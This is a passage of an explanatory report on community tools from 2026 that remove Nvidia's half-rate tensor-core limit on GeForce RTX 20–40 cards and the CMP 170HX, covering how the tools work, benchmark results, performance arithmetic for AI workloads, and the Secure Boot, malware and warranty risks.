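In June 2026 Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a way to remove the limits on Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card without altering the VBIOS. The paper is called *A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). Nvidia had recorded the card's restrictions in one-time fuses, which nobody can reset, but the fuses only store the settings. Firmware on a small security processor inside the GPU reads and enforces them. Pry used a flaw in that firmware to override the settings without opening the card or having Nvidia's signing keys. King of Computer Media treats the flaw as a wider security problem because newer data-centre chips rely on the same kind of firmware to protect customers'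 data.

The gains were much larger than those from the half-rate unlock. In *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user's tests of eight unlocked cards in July 2026 showed 12.6 TFLOPS in FP32, exactly the calculated peak. In BF16, the tensor cores reached 171 TFLOPS when multiplying whole matrices, about 85% of the theoretical peak for 70 of the A100's multiprocessors. Each card had 64 GB of usable memory. 8-bit integer calculations were still limited to about a quarter of the FP16 speed, though on an A100 they run twice as fast as FP16.

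Used cards that had sold for $100 to $200 soon cost more than $1,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. Buyers took a risk, because Nvidia may have switched off some of the memory for being faulty. On many cards only 32 or 40 GB worked reliably.

The October 2026 tools came out of this kind of work. A developer called Zagitta adapted techniques for unlocking CMP cards to the RTX 30 series, according to WinFuture's *Schlechte Nachricht für Gamer* (2026). WinFuture doesn't name the people behind the CMP techniques. Pry is the most likely source, having published four months earlier on a chip of the same Ampere generation, but this is an inference.

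### Where the limits sat

| Limit | Where Nvidia enforced it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| LHR on the first RTX 3060 cards | Driver, protected by checks in the VBIOS and chip | Less than a month |
| LHR on cards made from May 2021 | Driver, with a VBIOS that rejected older drivers | 3 months until the 70% workaround, 12 months until full removal |
| Direct transfer between GeForce cards | Driver | Still in Nvidia's own driver in February 2026, but absent from the modified one |
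| CMP 170HX arithmetic and memory size | Fuses in the chip, enforced by firmware | Nearly 5 years, with 8-bit arithmetic still limited |
| CMP 170HX connection speed | Chip settings and parts missing from the circuit board | Only partly lifted by software |

The LHR limiter must have been in software, since Nvidia could remove it with a driver update. The VBIOS and the chip only controlled which drivers the card would accept. The CMP 170HX's circuit board is missing parts that software can't replace, so an owner who wants the full connection width has to solder them on.

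The table suggests that fuses and firmware are much harder to bypass than drivers. They probably are, but people also had less reason to try. LHR cost miners money every day it stayed in place, and several companies competed to remove it. Hardly anyone wanted a CMP 170HX after Ethereum mining ended, until demand for AI made a cheap card with up to 80 GB of hidden memory worth trying to unlock.

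## October 2026: tools that lift the limit on three generations

Zagitta's gpu-unlock, the first tool to lift the half-rate limit, was public by 24 October 2026 and probably several days earlier. On the 24th, HardverFokusz.hu's *Felszabadították az Nvidia RTX 30-as kártyáit* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, described it as an open-source tool that speeds up the tensor cores of RTX 30 cards on Linux. *RTX 30シリーズのAI性能が最大2倍に*, an article on the Japanese software blog ソフトアンテナ, links to a test of gpu-unlock on the ComfyUI Wiki, a site about an image-generation program. The test's web address contains the date 18 October.

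Over the weekend of Saturday the 24th, coverage expanded from one generation of cards to three. In the early hours of Sunday, TweakPC's *RTX 3090 Ti GPU-Unlock bringt 80 % mehr Performance in Tensor-Core-Compute* (2026) still covered only the RTX 30 series. By Sunday afternoon in the United States, *Modders Unlock GeForce RTX 20, 30 And 40 GPUs* (Harper, 2026) reported unlocks for the RTX 20 and 40 series as well. According to Olšan, the RTX 40 version came before the RTX 20 one. Neither has a known release date, and both could have been online for some days before journalists noticed them.

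Most of the coverage followed on Monday and Tuesday, in English, German, Czech, Portuguese and Japanese. By Monday more than 6,800 people had starred (roughly, bookmarked) gpu-unlock on GitHub, where its developer published it.

The number of articles is weak evidence of how well the tools work, because the articles share a few sources. Tom's Hardware credits its story to VideoCardz, and WinFuture takes part of its account from TechPowerUp. Harper's article includes a post from the social-media account Pirat_Nation, whose figures for the RTX 4090 and RTX 3090 Ti also appear, with identical decimals, in WinFuture and TechSpot. Most of these figures come from the developers' project pages.

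### Two names for the RTX 20 version

The developers are known only by their GitHub account names. JustAResearcher published the RTX 40 version, gpu-unlock-ada, which TechSpot describes as an adaptation of Zagitta's code.

The press credits the RTX 20 version to two different people. TechSpot links to a GitHub project called turing-unlock by the user nlzy, while WinFuture links to Turing-unlock by haohervchb. One could be a copy of the other, since GitHub lets anyone copy a public project into their own account, and the copy normally keeps the name. Alternatively, two developers could have adapted gpu-unlock separately and both chosen the obvious name.

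The published measurements don't settle whether one developer or two did the work. TechSpot reports that nlzy's tool made FP16 matrix multiplication 36% to 64% faster on an RTX 2080 Ti. WinFuture reports a gain of about 85% for the same model but doesn't say whose test produced it. The difference could come from two developers testing separate cards, or from one developer measuring both the peak rate and the matrix-multiplication speed. TechSpot describes nlzy's version in more detail, including the card used for testing. It is unknown which version came first.

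Accounts of the method's origin also differ. Olšan thinks it resembles the way miners removed the Lite Hash Rate (LHR) limit, while WinFuture and ソフトアンテナ trace it to the unlocking of Nvidia's CMP mining cards. The second account is more convincing because the limits on the CMP 170HX, like the half-rate limit, slowed particular instructions whichever program used them. LHR reacted only to mining and relied on the driver, the chip and the VBIOS working together.

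### What happens when the computer starts

Zagitta wrote gpu-unlock as a Linux kernel module, which is code that runs as part of the kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel module can control hardware directly, which ordinary programs can't do.

The module runs during startup, before Nvidia's regular driver loads. According to TechSpot, it rewrites two registers that select speeds in the GPU and then resets the card. The driver then takes control of the card as usual, and AI programs get the full rate without any changes.

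The module has to run before Nvidia's driver because the setting can't be changed once the driver has control of the card, according to ソフトアンテナ. Users can therefore keep Nvidia's own driver and update it without patching each new version, unlike miners who had to stay on an old driver to get around LHR.

The setting controls how often the chip issues certain instructions to its tensor cores. Olšan explains that, with the limit in place, the chip issues these instructions half as often when the total is in FP32. Each instruction still does the same amount of work, which fits the halved work per cycle in Nvidia's specifications. The unlock therefore lets the existing cores work at a rate they already reach in the other mode, without switching on spare tensor cores or raising the clock speed.

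The change is temporary, but accounts differ on how long it lasts. Olšan writes that it lasts until the computer restarts, while WinFuture, citing TechPowerUp, says that it lasts until the card loses power. WinFuture's version is probably more exact. The module resets the card after changing the registers, so the new setting must survive at least that kind of reset, and an ordinary restart usually leaves the power on. Huculak (2026), in *Your NVIDIA GPU may have more AI performance to give*, says that users of a later tool for Windows and Linux must repeat the unlock after every cold boot, a start with the computer fully off, which also suggests that the setting is lost when the power is cut.

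Users of gpu-unlock will hardly notice the difference, because the module runs each time the computer starts. It also restores the unlock when the computer wakes from sleep, which takes about a second, but it doesn't support hibernation.

### "Firmware exploit", software limit or hardware limit?

Tom's Hardware calls the method a "firmware exploit", which implies that the tools work through firmware and take advantage of a flaw in it to do something the maker tried to prevent.

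"Firmware exploit" may be right, though the firmware can't be the VBIOS, since TechSpot, TweakPC and WinFuture agree that users don't have to flash it. The GPU's control processors also run firmware. Pry's method for the CMP 170HX relied on a flaw in firmware of this kind, and gpu-unlock grew out of work on CMP cards. ソフトアンテナ mentions that gpu-unlock uses firmware files but doesn't explain what they are for.

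None of the press accounts identifies a flaw, however. The chip may simply accept changes to these registers from any software with enough privileges. In that case the developers found a setting that Nvidia never documented, and "exploit" would be too strong a word.

Software alone can remove the half rate, and other writers describe it as a software limit. The Pirat_Nation post in Harper's article refers to "software-level limits", and Rockweew (2026), in *Mod dobra desempenho de IA em placas GeForce RTX*, calls it a limitation of Nvidia's software. The limit isn't in the driver, though many readers will take "Nvidia's software" to mean that. The same unaltered driver runs a card at half speed without the tool and at full speed with it.

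HardverFokusz.hu writes that the tool overwrites hardware registers. The limit does take effect in hardware, since circuits in the chip issue the instructions and a setting stored in the chip determines how often. But the full-speed circuits are present and working in GeForce cards, so calling it a hardware limit could wrongly suggest that Nvidia left something out, as it did on the CMP 170HX's circuit board, or disabled it permanently.

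Olšan, the most careful of the journalists, writes that either a control unit in the GPU or its firmware limits the speed. The developer, Zagitta, avoids the disputed words in the *gpu-unlock* summary, promising only to raise the "instruction issue rate" of RTX 30 cards to that of "their professional equivalents". The safest description is that the chip enforces a limit according to a setting that software can change if it runs early enough.

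It is still unclear where the half-speed setting comes from each time the card starts. The VBIOS or other firmware could write it, or the chip could read it from fuses that Nvidia burned at the factory, as happens with the restrictions on the CMP 170HX. The driver is an unlikely source, because it loads after the module and would presumably undo the module's change. No one has publicly explained why the chip accepts a new setting from software that Nvidia didn't sign, or why it stops doing so once the driver is in control. The answers would help show how easily Nvidia could bring the limit back.

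### Which cards the tools cover

| Series | Tool | Developer | Cards named in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 30 | gpu-unlock | Zagitta | RTX 3090 Ti, RTX 3090 |
| RTX 40 | gpu-unlock-ada | JustAResearcher | RTX 4090 |
| RTX 20 | turing-unlock | nlzy or haohervchb | RTX 2080 Ti |

All four cards in the table have the largest gaming chip of their generation. AI hobbyists are also most likely to own these cards, because they have the most memory. nlzy's RTX 2080 Ti had been converted from the original 11 GB of memory to 22 GB. Such conversions are popular with people who build AI computers on a small budget, according to TechSpot.

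There is less evidence for cheaper cards. ソフトアンテナ lists four chips that gpu-unlock supports, which cover most of the RTX 30 series, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 3090 Ti. Nvidia's published specifications apply the half rate to the smaller cards too, so the tool should help them in the same way. But as Huculak points out about the later Windows and Linux tool, support for a chip doesn't mean that anyone has published results for every card that uses it. That tool lists desktop and laptop cards from all three series but has known problems with some RTX 20 models. Its developer thinks it could also work on the GTX 16 series, cheaper Turing cards without tensor cores, but says this needs more testing.

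On RTX 30 cards, the unlock speeds up TF32, as well as FP16 and BF16 with FP32 accumulation. On RTX 20 cards, it speeds up only FP16, because Turing's tensor cores can't process BF16 or TF32. INT8 doesn't get faster, since GeForce cards already run it at the full rate.

Nvidia's Ada paper lists the RTX 4090 as running FP8 with FP32 accumulation at the full rate, while its Blackwell paper lists half that rate. Huculak reports that the later tool's developer measured FP8 speeds up to about 1.9 times as high after the unlock. A gain that large would be hard to explain if FP8 had already been running at the full rate, so the Blackwell paper's lower figure is probably correct for a card with the limit in place.

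The RTX 50 series has the same half-rate limit, but the October tools don't remove it. WinFuture reported on 26 October that nobody had a working solution for these cards, and Olšan wrote much the same. On 2 November, Huculak still listed the series as unsupported by the later tool. Nvidia may have changed how its newer chips store or protect the setting, or developers may need more time. The work on CMP cards gave them a head start with the RTX 30 series, which belongs to the same chip generation as the CMP 170HX. No public evidence supports either explanation.

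For FP16 operations with FP32 accumulation, an unlocked RTX 4090, Nvidia's previous flagship, has a peak rate of about 330 TFLOPS, while the current flagship, the RTX 5090, is still limited to 209.5.

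## October and November 2026: what the tests measured

The unlocked RTX 4090's lead over the RTX 5090 mostly disappears when the card multiplies whole matrices. The unlock doubled the 4090's peak rate from 165.6 to 331.6 TFLOPS, but an independent owner who timed matrix multiplication on one found gains of only 12% to 34%, according to TechSpot. Even if that card had reached its old peak of about 165 TFLOPS before the unlock, those gains would have raised it to between 185 and 221 TFLOPS. Nvidia lists the 5090, which still has the limit, at 209.5 TFLOPS.

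RTX 30 cards gained more. In Zagitta's own test, an RTX 3090 Ti went from 87.5 to 157.4 TFLOPS when multiplying BF16 matrices. That is slightly above the peak of 154.8 TFLOPS that Nvidia lists for the RTX A6000, a workstation card with the same chip. However, the 3090 Ti could draw 450 watts, compared with 300 for the A6000.

In matrix tests, the 4090 has gained the least of any card with published results. The Pirat_Nation post that Harper quotes would lead readers to think it had gained the most, because the post lists the 4090's peak rate right above the 3090 Ti's matrix speed without distinguishing the two measures.

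### Peak rates and undescribed tests

A peak-rate test keeps the tensor cores supplied with instructions and counts how many they complete per second. It shows whether the limit is gone, but not how fast a program will run.

Some of the speeds were published without a description of the test. HardverFokusz.hu's *Jelentős AI-gyorsítás Nvidia kártyákon moddal* (2026) gives one such result for the RTX 2070. ソフトアンテナ's *NVIDIA GeForceのAI性能制限を解除する「nv-uefi-unlocker」が登場、FP16性能は最大65％向上* gives another for the laptop version of the RTX 4060, an increase of up to 65%. The 65% figure also appears in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Open-source USB tool unlocks Nvidia's half-speed GPU AI limiter on Windows*. Both results are for nv-uefi-unlocker, the later tool for Windows and Linux.

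| Card | Kind of test | Before → after (TFLOPS) | Gain | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Peak rate, FP16 | 165.6 → 331.6 | 100% | gpu-unlock-ada project page |
| RTX 2080 Ti | Probably peak rate, FP16 | 59.9 → 111 | 85% | Tester not named |
| RTX 2070 | Not described | 36 → 63 | 75% | Test of nv-uefi-unlocker |
| RTX 4060 Laptop | Not described, FP16 | Speeds not given | About 65% | Test of nv-uefi-unlocker |

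None of these results includes the card's power limit, but the formula for peak rates gives an estimate of the clock speeds. For the 4090, both speeds correspond to a clock of 2.53 GHz, so the card didn't slow down when its tensor cores did twice as much work. The 2080 Ti's speeds would fit a peak-rate test in which the clock fell from 1.72 to 1.59 GHz. Graphics cards lower their clocks when they reach their power limit, which would explain why the 2080 Ti gained 85% and not 100%.

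### Matrix multiplication

Most of the matrix results come from the gpu-unlock project page. In October, Zagitta listed results for three RTX 30 cards at stated power limits. By 1 December, Zagitta had added figures from users' reports for cards including the RTX 3060 and RTX 4080. 新浪网's *免费提升近一倍AI算力！开源工具解锁RTX 30系显卡* (2026) reports tests by two RTX 3090 owners, and the post in Harper's article reports another.

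| Card | Format | Before → after (TFLOPS) | Gain | Power limit | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Not stated | Not stated | 12–34% | Not stated | Independent owner |
| RTX 4080 | BF16 | 104 → 193 | 87% | Not stated | Users |
| RTX 3090 Ti | BF16 | 87.5 → 157.4 | 80% | 450 W | Zagitta |
| RTX 3090 Ti | FP16 | 87.5 → 118.4 | 35% | 450 W | Zagitta |
| RTX 3090 Ti | TF32 | 42.6 → 82.6 | 94% | 450 W | Zagitta |
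| RTX 3090 | BF16 | 77.5 → 129.6 | 67% | Not stated | A user |
| RTX 3090 | Not stated | 75 → 135 | 80% | 360 W | Another user |
| RTX 3090 | Not stated | 73.0 → 122.8 | 68% | Not stated | Not named |
| RTX 3080 Ti | BF16 | 71.6 → 114.0 | 59% | 315 W | Not named |
| RTX 3080 Ti | TF32 | 35.7 → 65.3 | 83% | 315 W | Not named |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | FP16 and BF16 | About 65 → 110–113 | 70–74% | 320 W | Not named |
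| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | BF16 | 27 → 51 | 87% | Not stated | Users |
| RTX 2080 Ti | FP16 | Not stated | 36–64% | Not stated | nlzy |

The percentages for the 4080 and the 3060 come from the project and don't quite match its rounded speeds. Its December list also shows the 4090 going from 165 to 329 TFLOPS under matrix multiplication, but marks this as the theoretical maximum, so the figure belongs with the peak rates.

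The evidence is strongest for the RTX 3090. Its three results all lie between 67% and 80%, and the project's December figure for the card is 65%. By then, Zagitta had also received more than 100 user reports for the RTX 30 series. The reports came from volunteers whose computers had different software and power settings, and people who gained little may not have sent in their results. Still, it's unlikely that so many owners measured a gain that didn't exist.

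The evidence for the other two series is weaker. The 4090's matrix result comes from a single owner, and the 2080 Ti's comes from the tool's developer. Most news coverage repeats the developers' figures, so it adds little independent confirmation. A test by an established reviewer who recorded clock speeds and power use would be stronger evidence than most of the figures above.

### Why the 4090's matrices gain so little

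Olšan guesses in *Odemykání GPU je zpět. Mod obnovuje uměle omezený výkon karet GeForce* that some results fall short of double because the card runs into another limit, such as memory bandwidth or power. The published numbers allow a rough test of both ideas.

Memory bandwidth is unlikely to be the main cause for large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with N rows and N columns takes 2N³ operations. In a 16-bit format, the card reads two matrices and writes one, moving 6N² bytes if it moves each number only once, so it does N/3 operations per byte. The 4090's memory moves about 1,008 gigabytes per second, so at 330 TFLOPS the card can do about 327 operations in the time it takes to move a byte.

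Memory therefore becomes the bottleneck when N is below about 980. With N = 8,192, the multiplication needs 2,731 operations per byte, more than eight times the threshold. Real software reads some numbers more than once, but the chip keeps much of the data in its own fast memory, so memory is unlikely to be the bottleneck at this size. Memory could explain the low gains if the 4090's owner tested small or very narrow matrices, but TechSpot doesn't give the sizes.

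The 3090 Ti's results are also evidence against memory as the cause of the smaller gains. FP16 and BF16 numbers are the same size, so the card moves the same amount of data for each, yet BF16 gained 80% and FP16 only 35%. TF32 numbers take up twice as much memory, but the card processes them half as fast, so it needs about the same number of bytes per second. If memory were limiting BF16, it should limit TF32 equally, but TF32 gained 94%. This comparison assumes that Zagitta used the same matrix sizes for each format.

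Power is a better explanation. A tensor core that does twice as many multiplications per cycle uses more electricity, and a card that reaches its power limit lowers its clock. Zagitta says the 4090 gains little in large matrix multiplications because it reaches its standard power limit before its tensor cores reach full speed.

The 3090 Ti seems to have slowed down in this way. Before the unlock, it reached 87.5 TFLOPS, more than the 80 that Nvidia lists as its peak, which is possible because cards often run faster than their specified clock speed. By the formula for peak rates, it must have been running at 2.03 GHz or more. After the unlock, it reached 157.4 TFLOPS, which required only 1.83 GHz. If a lower clock speed was the only reason the rate rose by 80% rather than doubling, the clock speed fell by about 10%.

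If power is the main limit, cards with more power for each tensor core should gain more. The RTX 30 results mostly follow this pattern:

| Card | Power limit | Tensor cores | Watts per tensor core | Gain in matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 170 W (standard) | 112 | 1.52 | 87% |
| RTX 3090 Ti | 450 W | 336 | 1.34 | 80% |
| RTX 3080 | 320 W | 272 | 1.18 | 70–74% |
| RTX 3090 | 360 W | 328 | 1.10 | 80% |
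| RTX 3080 Ti | 315 W | 320 | 0.98 | 59% |

Only the 3090 is out of order. The table uses the BF16 results where the format is known, and it relies on the assumption that the 3060's users hadn't changed the power limit. It also doesn't account for the power that the memory and the rest of the card use. The table is only suggestive, because it covers five cards and the results come from several testers.

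The two RTX 40 desktop cards are in the expected order too. At standard limits, the 4080 has 1.05 watts per tensor core and the 4090 has 0.88. (These numbers aren't comparable with the RTX 30 series, whose older chips need more power for the same work.) But the 4080 gained 87% and the 4090 only 12–34%, and 16% less power per core seems too small a difference to explain that gap. A lower clock alone would explain it only if the 4090's clock had fallen by 33% to 44%. Power is probably not the only cause, unless the 4090's owner had set a lower power limit, as people who run AI models at home often do to save electricity and reduce noise.

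The 4090's peak-rate test apparently didn't reach the power limit, probably because such a test can reuse the same few numbers. Multiplying large matrices requires constantly moving new numbers through the chip, which takes a lot of power.

Software could account for the rest, though this is conjecture. Programs normally use a library for matrix multiplication, which contains many routines and selects one according to the card, the number format and the size of the matrices. Nvidia had no reason to choose routines for a full-speed GeForce card, because it didn't sell one. A routine that delivers data just fast enough for half-speed tensor cores would leave full-speed ones idle some of the time. Better routines for the 4090's chip probably exist, since the RTX 6000 Ada uses the same chip without the limit, but the library may not select them when it detects a gaming card.

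The 3090 Ti's weak FP16 result fits best with a poor choice of software routine in that test, which would explain why the RTX 3080 didn't have the same problem. Power use is a less likely cause. FP16 multiplications might use more power than BF16 ones because FP16 has three more bits of precision, but both formats gained about the same on the 3080.

Uneven division of the work among the multiprocessors can't explain the small gains, because it lowers the speed by the same proportion before and after the unlock. The cause must be something that matters more once the tensor cores are faster.

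A simple test could separate the remaining causes. If the 4090's clock drops sharply during a multiplication after the unlock, and a higher power limit brings the speed back up, power is limiting the speed. If the clock stays high and the speed is still poor, data is reaching the tensor cores too slowly, and better routines might help.

### Reading prompts

Language models gain mainly in prompt processing, when the card handles many tokens at once. In Zagitta's October results, an RTX 3090 with vLLM, a program for running language models, processed prompts 33% faster, while token generation hardly changed. 新浪网 reports a gain of about 16% for a prompt of 16,000 tokens, also with no change in generation. TechSpot gives a range of 14% to 36%.

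A short formula shows why these gains are so much smaller than the doubled peak rate. Let p be the share of a program's running time that it spends on the limited arithmetic. If the unlock doubles the speed of that part, its time falls from p to p/2, and the other 1 − p stays the same. The new running time is 1 − p/2 of the old one, so the program runs

1 / (1 − p/2)

times as fast. For p = 0.25, that is 1 / 0.875, or a gain of 14%. For p = 0.5 the gain is 33%, and for p = 0.74 it is 59%. The range in TechSpot's article therefore corresponds to programs that spent between a quarter and slightly more than half of their time on the limited arithmetic.

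The real shares are probably higher, because the arithmetic didn't quite double in speed. If arithmetic that takes up a share p of the running time becomes s times as fast, the whole program runs 1 / (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. One user measured a matrix gain of 67% on an RTX 3090. With that gain, the 33% gain in the vLLM test would mean that limited arithmetic took up about 62% of the time.

The speedup depends as much on the software as on the card. By December, Zagitta gave a range of 25% to 55% for prompt processing with models in FP16 or BF16, or compressed with AWQ or GPTQ. These two compression methods store the weights in fewer bits, usually four, but the software generally expands them to 16 bits before multiplying, so the tensor cores still use the slow mode.

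In llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models at home, the speedup with compressed models was only 0% to 15%. This is probably because llama.cpp does much of the arithmetic for these models with 8-bit whole numbers, which GeForce cards already process at full speed. The unlock may therefore do almost nothing for the many hobbyists who use these programs because compression lets them fit a larger model on a gaming card.

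The nv-uefi-unlocker developer reports a gain of up to 19% for prompt processing, which is smaller than Zagitta's, and about 5% for token generation, where Zagitta lists no change. Huculak warns against applying these figures to other computers, because they come from two graphics cards running a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Two cards sharing a model also spend time exchanging data, which faster tensor cores can't speed up.

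### Writing answers

Token generation stays the same because the card has to read the model's weights again for every token. Take a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each, or 14 GB in total. An RTX 3090 reads 936 gigabytes per second from its memory, so reading all the weights once takes about 15 milliseconds. With one user, the card can't generate more than

936 / 14 ≈ 67

tokens per second. The unlock doesn't affect either number, so the maximum is 67 with or without it.

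The arithmetic takes very little of that time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, 14 billion operations in all. These take 0.2 milliseconds at the 3090's limited peak of 71 TFLOPS and 0.1 milliseconds at double that speed. Even if the card couldn't calculate and read at the same time, the unlock would save 0.1 milliseconds out of about 15, which is less than 1%.

Compressing the model helps far more because it reduces the amount of data to read, which is why compression has been so popular with owners of gaming cards. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up about 3.5 GB, and the maximum rises to around 267 tokens per second.

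Arithmetic can become the bottleneck on a server that answers many people at once, because the card reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token. A 3090 with the limit can do about 76 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a 16-bit model needs one operation per byte for each user, so arithmetic would become the bottleneck only with about 76 simultaneous conversations. In practice the number is higher because the card also has to read stored data about each conversation, and few people with one gaming card have that many users.

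The speedup a user notices depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. Suppose a chatbot spends 2 seconds processing a question and 10 seconds writing the answer. If prompt processing becomes 33% faster, the total falls from 12 seconds to 11.5. A program that summarizes long documents might spend 10 seconds processing each one and 2 seconds writing the summary. The same speedup would cut its total to about 9.5 seconds, so it could summarize 26% more documents per hour.

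### Images, video and training

Image generation showed some of the largest gains in complete programs. One user tested an RTX 3090 Ti in ComfyUI, with results that Zagitta included on the project page:

| Image model | Format | Gain in images per hour |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Image SFT | BF16 | 58.6% |
| Qwen-Image 2.1 Turbo | BF16 | 57.2% |
| Z-Image Turbo | BF16 | 56.1% |
| MOSS-Image SFT | INT8 | 0.3% |

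The INT8 result makes this the most convincing test of a whole program. The user ran the same model on the same card in two formats, and only the one affected by the limit became faster. A higher clock speed, a newer driver or some other improvement to the computer should have made INT8 faster as well.

The images were identical with and without the unlock. Zagitta also states that calculations give the same results down to the last bit. This is expected because the tensor cores still keep their totals in FP32 and only compute the products faster.

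By the formula above, a gain of 58.6% means that the program spent about 74% of its time on the arithmetic that Nvidia had limited, if that arithmetic doubled in speed. If it sped up by 80%, as Zagitta measured for BF16 matrices on a 3090 Ti, the share would be about 83%. Image generators spend so much of their time on this arithmetic because they process the whole picture at every step, while a language model has to reread all its weights to produce each small piece of output.

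Gains were smaller in other image tests. HardverFokusz.hu reports that an RTX 3080 with nv-uefi-unlocker ran SDXL, an image model from 2023, 28.8% faster in ComfyUI. That is just below Zagitta's December range of 30% to 55% for SDXL and similar models. The 3080's matrix speed can rise by more than 70%, so the difference from the 3090 Ti probably comes mostly from the image model and the settings.

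Attention became 50% to 60% faster in the user reports that Zagitta collected. Programs that already use SageAttention should see a smaller speedup in attention, because SageAttention was designed partly to avoid the slow mode.

There is little separate information about video generation. The developer of nv-uefi-unlocker reports gains of 14% to 75% for image and video generation together. To gain 75%, a program would have to spend about 86% of its time on arithmetic that doubles in speed, which is plausible for a generator that does little else. The same developer measured gains of up to 94% for individual steps of AI models in DirectML, Microsoft's system for running AI on Windows graphics cards. A single step can come much closer to double speed than a complete program because it can consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication.

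Huculak also repeats the developer's claim that tensor-core speed rose by up to about 2.6 times. Removing a half-rate limit can at most double the work per cycle, so it can't account for the whole increase. The card may have run at a higher clock in the second test, or other software or settings may have changed between the tests. Until someone explains the figure, it isn't good evidence for the size of the gain.

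The published results also disagree about FP8. Zagitta lists FP8 models among those that don't get faster, but nv-uefi-unlocker's developer measured speedups of up to about 1.9 times. Both could be right, because a test of FP8 with FP32 totals might show a large gain, while a program that uses FP16 totals or spends most of its time reading from memory would show none. Neither set of results includes enough detail to check this.

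For fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, Zagitta gives a gain of 25% to 50% in BF16. This covers both full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and needs much less memory. A 10-hour training run would take between 6 hours 40 minutes and 8 hours. The range comes from user reports, not a controlled comparison, but it makes sense because training processes many examples together and normally uses FP32 totals.

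These users probably benefit most from the unlock. Fine-tuning can take days, so a 25% gain saves hours, while someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would save seconds.

### Games

No one has shown that the unlock improves performance in games. HardverFokusz.hu wrote in October that measurements had not confirmed higher frame rates, and its November article on nv-uefi-unlocker says the tool has no effect on games. Neither article gives frame rates from before and after the unlock. 新浪网 also reports no verified improvement in DLSS, the only feature in most games that uses tensor cores.

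A small effect is therefore possible, but a gain of about 1% would be hard to detect because two runs of the same game can easily differ by that much.

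## Late October to December 2026: a Windows tool, the risks and the reactions

The first unlock tools ran mainly on Linux, although most gamers use Windows. On 27 October TechSpot reported only a couple of experimental Windows versions, which their makers had tested on specific hardware. By 1 November a developer called physicsdolphin had released nv-uefi-unlocker, a free tool that runs from a USB drive before Windows or Linux starts.

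UEFI, the firmware on a computer's motherboard, starts the computer and can run small programs before it loads the operating system. nv-uefi-unlocker is one of these programs, so it works with either Windows or Linux. A Windows version of gpu-unlock, the original Linux kernel module, would have faced an extra obstacle, because Windows normally refuses to load kernel code that Microsoft hasn't signed.

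In *Windows 11 users can unlock more AI performance*, Huculak (2026) writes that the new tool combines and automates several earlier unlocking techniques. Users no longer had to install Linux and a kernel module, and Tom's Hardware called the unlock "a whole lot easier to try on Windows". They could now speed up AI programs that run only on Windows, or try the unlock on a laptop.

For someone who already uses Linux, gpu-unlock may still be more convenient. It loads automatically at every start, while users of the USB tool have to repeat the unlock after every cold boot. RTX 20 owners on Windows also have an extra configuration step. The USB tool doesn't support cards with the A100's chip design, such as the CMP 170HX mining card.

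### Secure Boot and anti-cheat software

According to HardverFokusz.hu, users of nv-uefi-unlocker have to turn off Secure Boot, which checks that only trusted software starts the computer. The motherboard stores a list of trusted keys, which on most PCs includes Microsoft's. UEFI checks that a program is signed with one of these keys before running it. The Windows boot loader then checks the Windows kernel, and the kernel checks the drivers.

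With Secure Boot off, the first of these checks is missing, and the motherboard will run any start-up program, including malware known as a bootkit. A bootkit can alter Windows in memory while it loads, switch off the later checks and hide from antivirus software, which starts after the bootkit. An attacker still has to get the bootkit onto the computer, usually through other malware that already has administrator rights. Secure Boot doesn't stop every bootkit. In 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, which got past it on fully updated Windows 11 computers.

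Anyone who uses the unlock regularly has to leave Secure Boot off or keep changing the setting. If the drive is encrypted, changing it can also trigger a Windows prompt for a recovery key, and some owners won't know where to find theirs.

Makers of online games rely on Secure Boot for a related reason. Some cheats load before Windows and hide from anti-cheat software, much as a bootkit hides from antivirus software. If an unknown program ran first, what Windows reports to the anti-cheat software may be false. Electronic Arts requires Secure Boot for *Battlefield 6*, and Riot Games requires it for *Valorant* on Windows 11. nv-uefi-unlocker doesn't help anyone cheat, but it runs unapproved code before Windows, which these companies want to prevent. Its users can't play such games until they turn Secure Boot back on.

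The lost protection may be acceptable on a computer that only runs AI models, but it is a worse trade on a family PC, where the owner gives up a security check and perhaps access to some games for a faster image generator.

### Failed starts and the warranty

WinFuture warns that the computer may not start if the tool and the hardware are incompatible. This should be easier to fix than a failed VBIOS flash, because the unlock doesn't change the firmware stored on the card. Someone who used the USB drive can switch the computer off completely and start it without the drive. A kernel module that loads automatically is harder to deal with, because the user has to stop it from loading before Linux can start normally.

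WinFuture also writes that the card's warranty lapses, but it doesn't cite any warranty terms. The terms vary because companies such as Asus and MSI sell most GeForce cards under their own warranties. Warranties commonly last two or three years, so many cards from the RTX 20 and 30 series, which came out in 2018 and 2020, are no longer covered. Late RTX 40 cards may still be. A manufacturer might struggle to prove that someone had used the unlock, since the setting disappears when the card loses power, but an owner can't count on a repair after running unsupported software.

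### Fake tools

A malicious copy of an unlock tool could do serious harm because the user would start it voluntarily with Secure Boot off, and it would run before any antivirus software. Criminals already targeted this audience in 2022 with a fake mining unlocker, which several news sites promoted before anyone found the malware.

There is no public sign of a fake version of the October tools, but people could easily mistake one for a real one. The developers are known only by account names, and news sites link to two different projects for the RTX 20 version. InsiderLLM says in *nvdriver Says It Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You. Yeah, Not Yet* that it keeps finding fake AI projects on GitHub. It judged the later project covered in that article genuine because the complete source code was public, there were no ready-made program files, and outside contributors were posting test logs from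 their own hardware. Open source code protects users less when they download a finished program, because the program may not match the published code.

### Could the unlock damage a card?

The developers disagree about the risk to the card. Zagitta, who wrote gpu-unlock, considers damage very unlikely because the card's usual throttling and power management stay active, according to TechSpot. nlzy, who wrote the RTX 20 version that TechSpot covers, warns that the high power use of fully loaded tensor cores could harm the card.

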